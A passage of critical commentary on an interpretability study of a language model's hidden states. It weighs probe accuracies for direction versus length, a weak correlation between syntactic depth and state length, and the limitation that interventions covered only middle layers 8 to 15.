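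The probes predicted part of speech from six classes, with a chance level of 16.7 per cent. Their accuracy was 82.3 per cent using the whole hidden state, 81.6 per cent using only its direction and 29.7 per cent using only its length. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction encodes syntax while length affects how the model uses it. But they probed part of speech and intervened on agreement, so the two results concern different properties. The gap between the whole state and direction alone also varies, from 0.7 points in these figures to an average of 11.7 points in a layer-by-layer table.

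One proposed explanation for the drop in agreement is that hidden states tend to be longer for words deeper in the syntactic tree. The correlation is only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in length. Randomly changing the lengths reduced the correlation by 75 per cent, while rotation reduced it by 11 per cent. This difference is expected because rotation does not change length directly.

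None of this supports a claim about which layers handle which level of language, because Vardhan and Teja intervened only on layers 8 to 15. They chose this range because the 2019 studies of BERT had linked middle layers to syntax and meaning. Repeating the experiment on layers 0 to 7 and 16 to 23 would show whether the crossover is specific to the middle layers.
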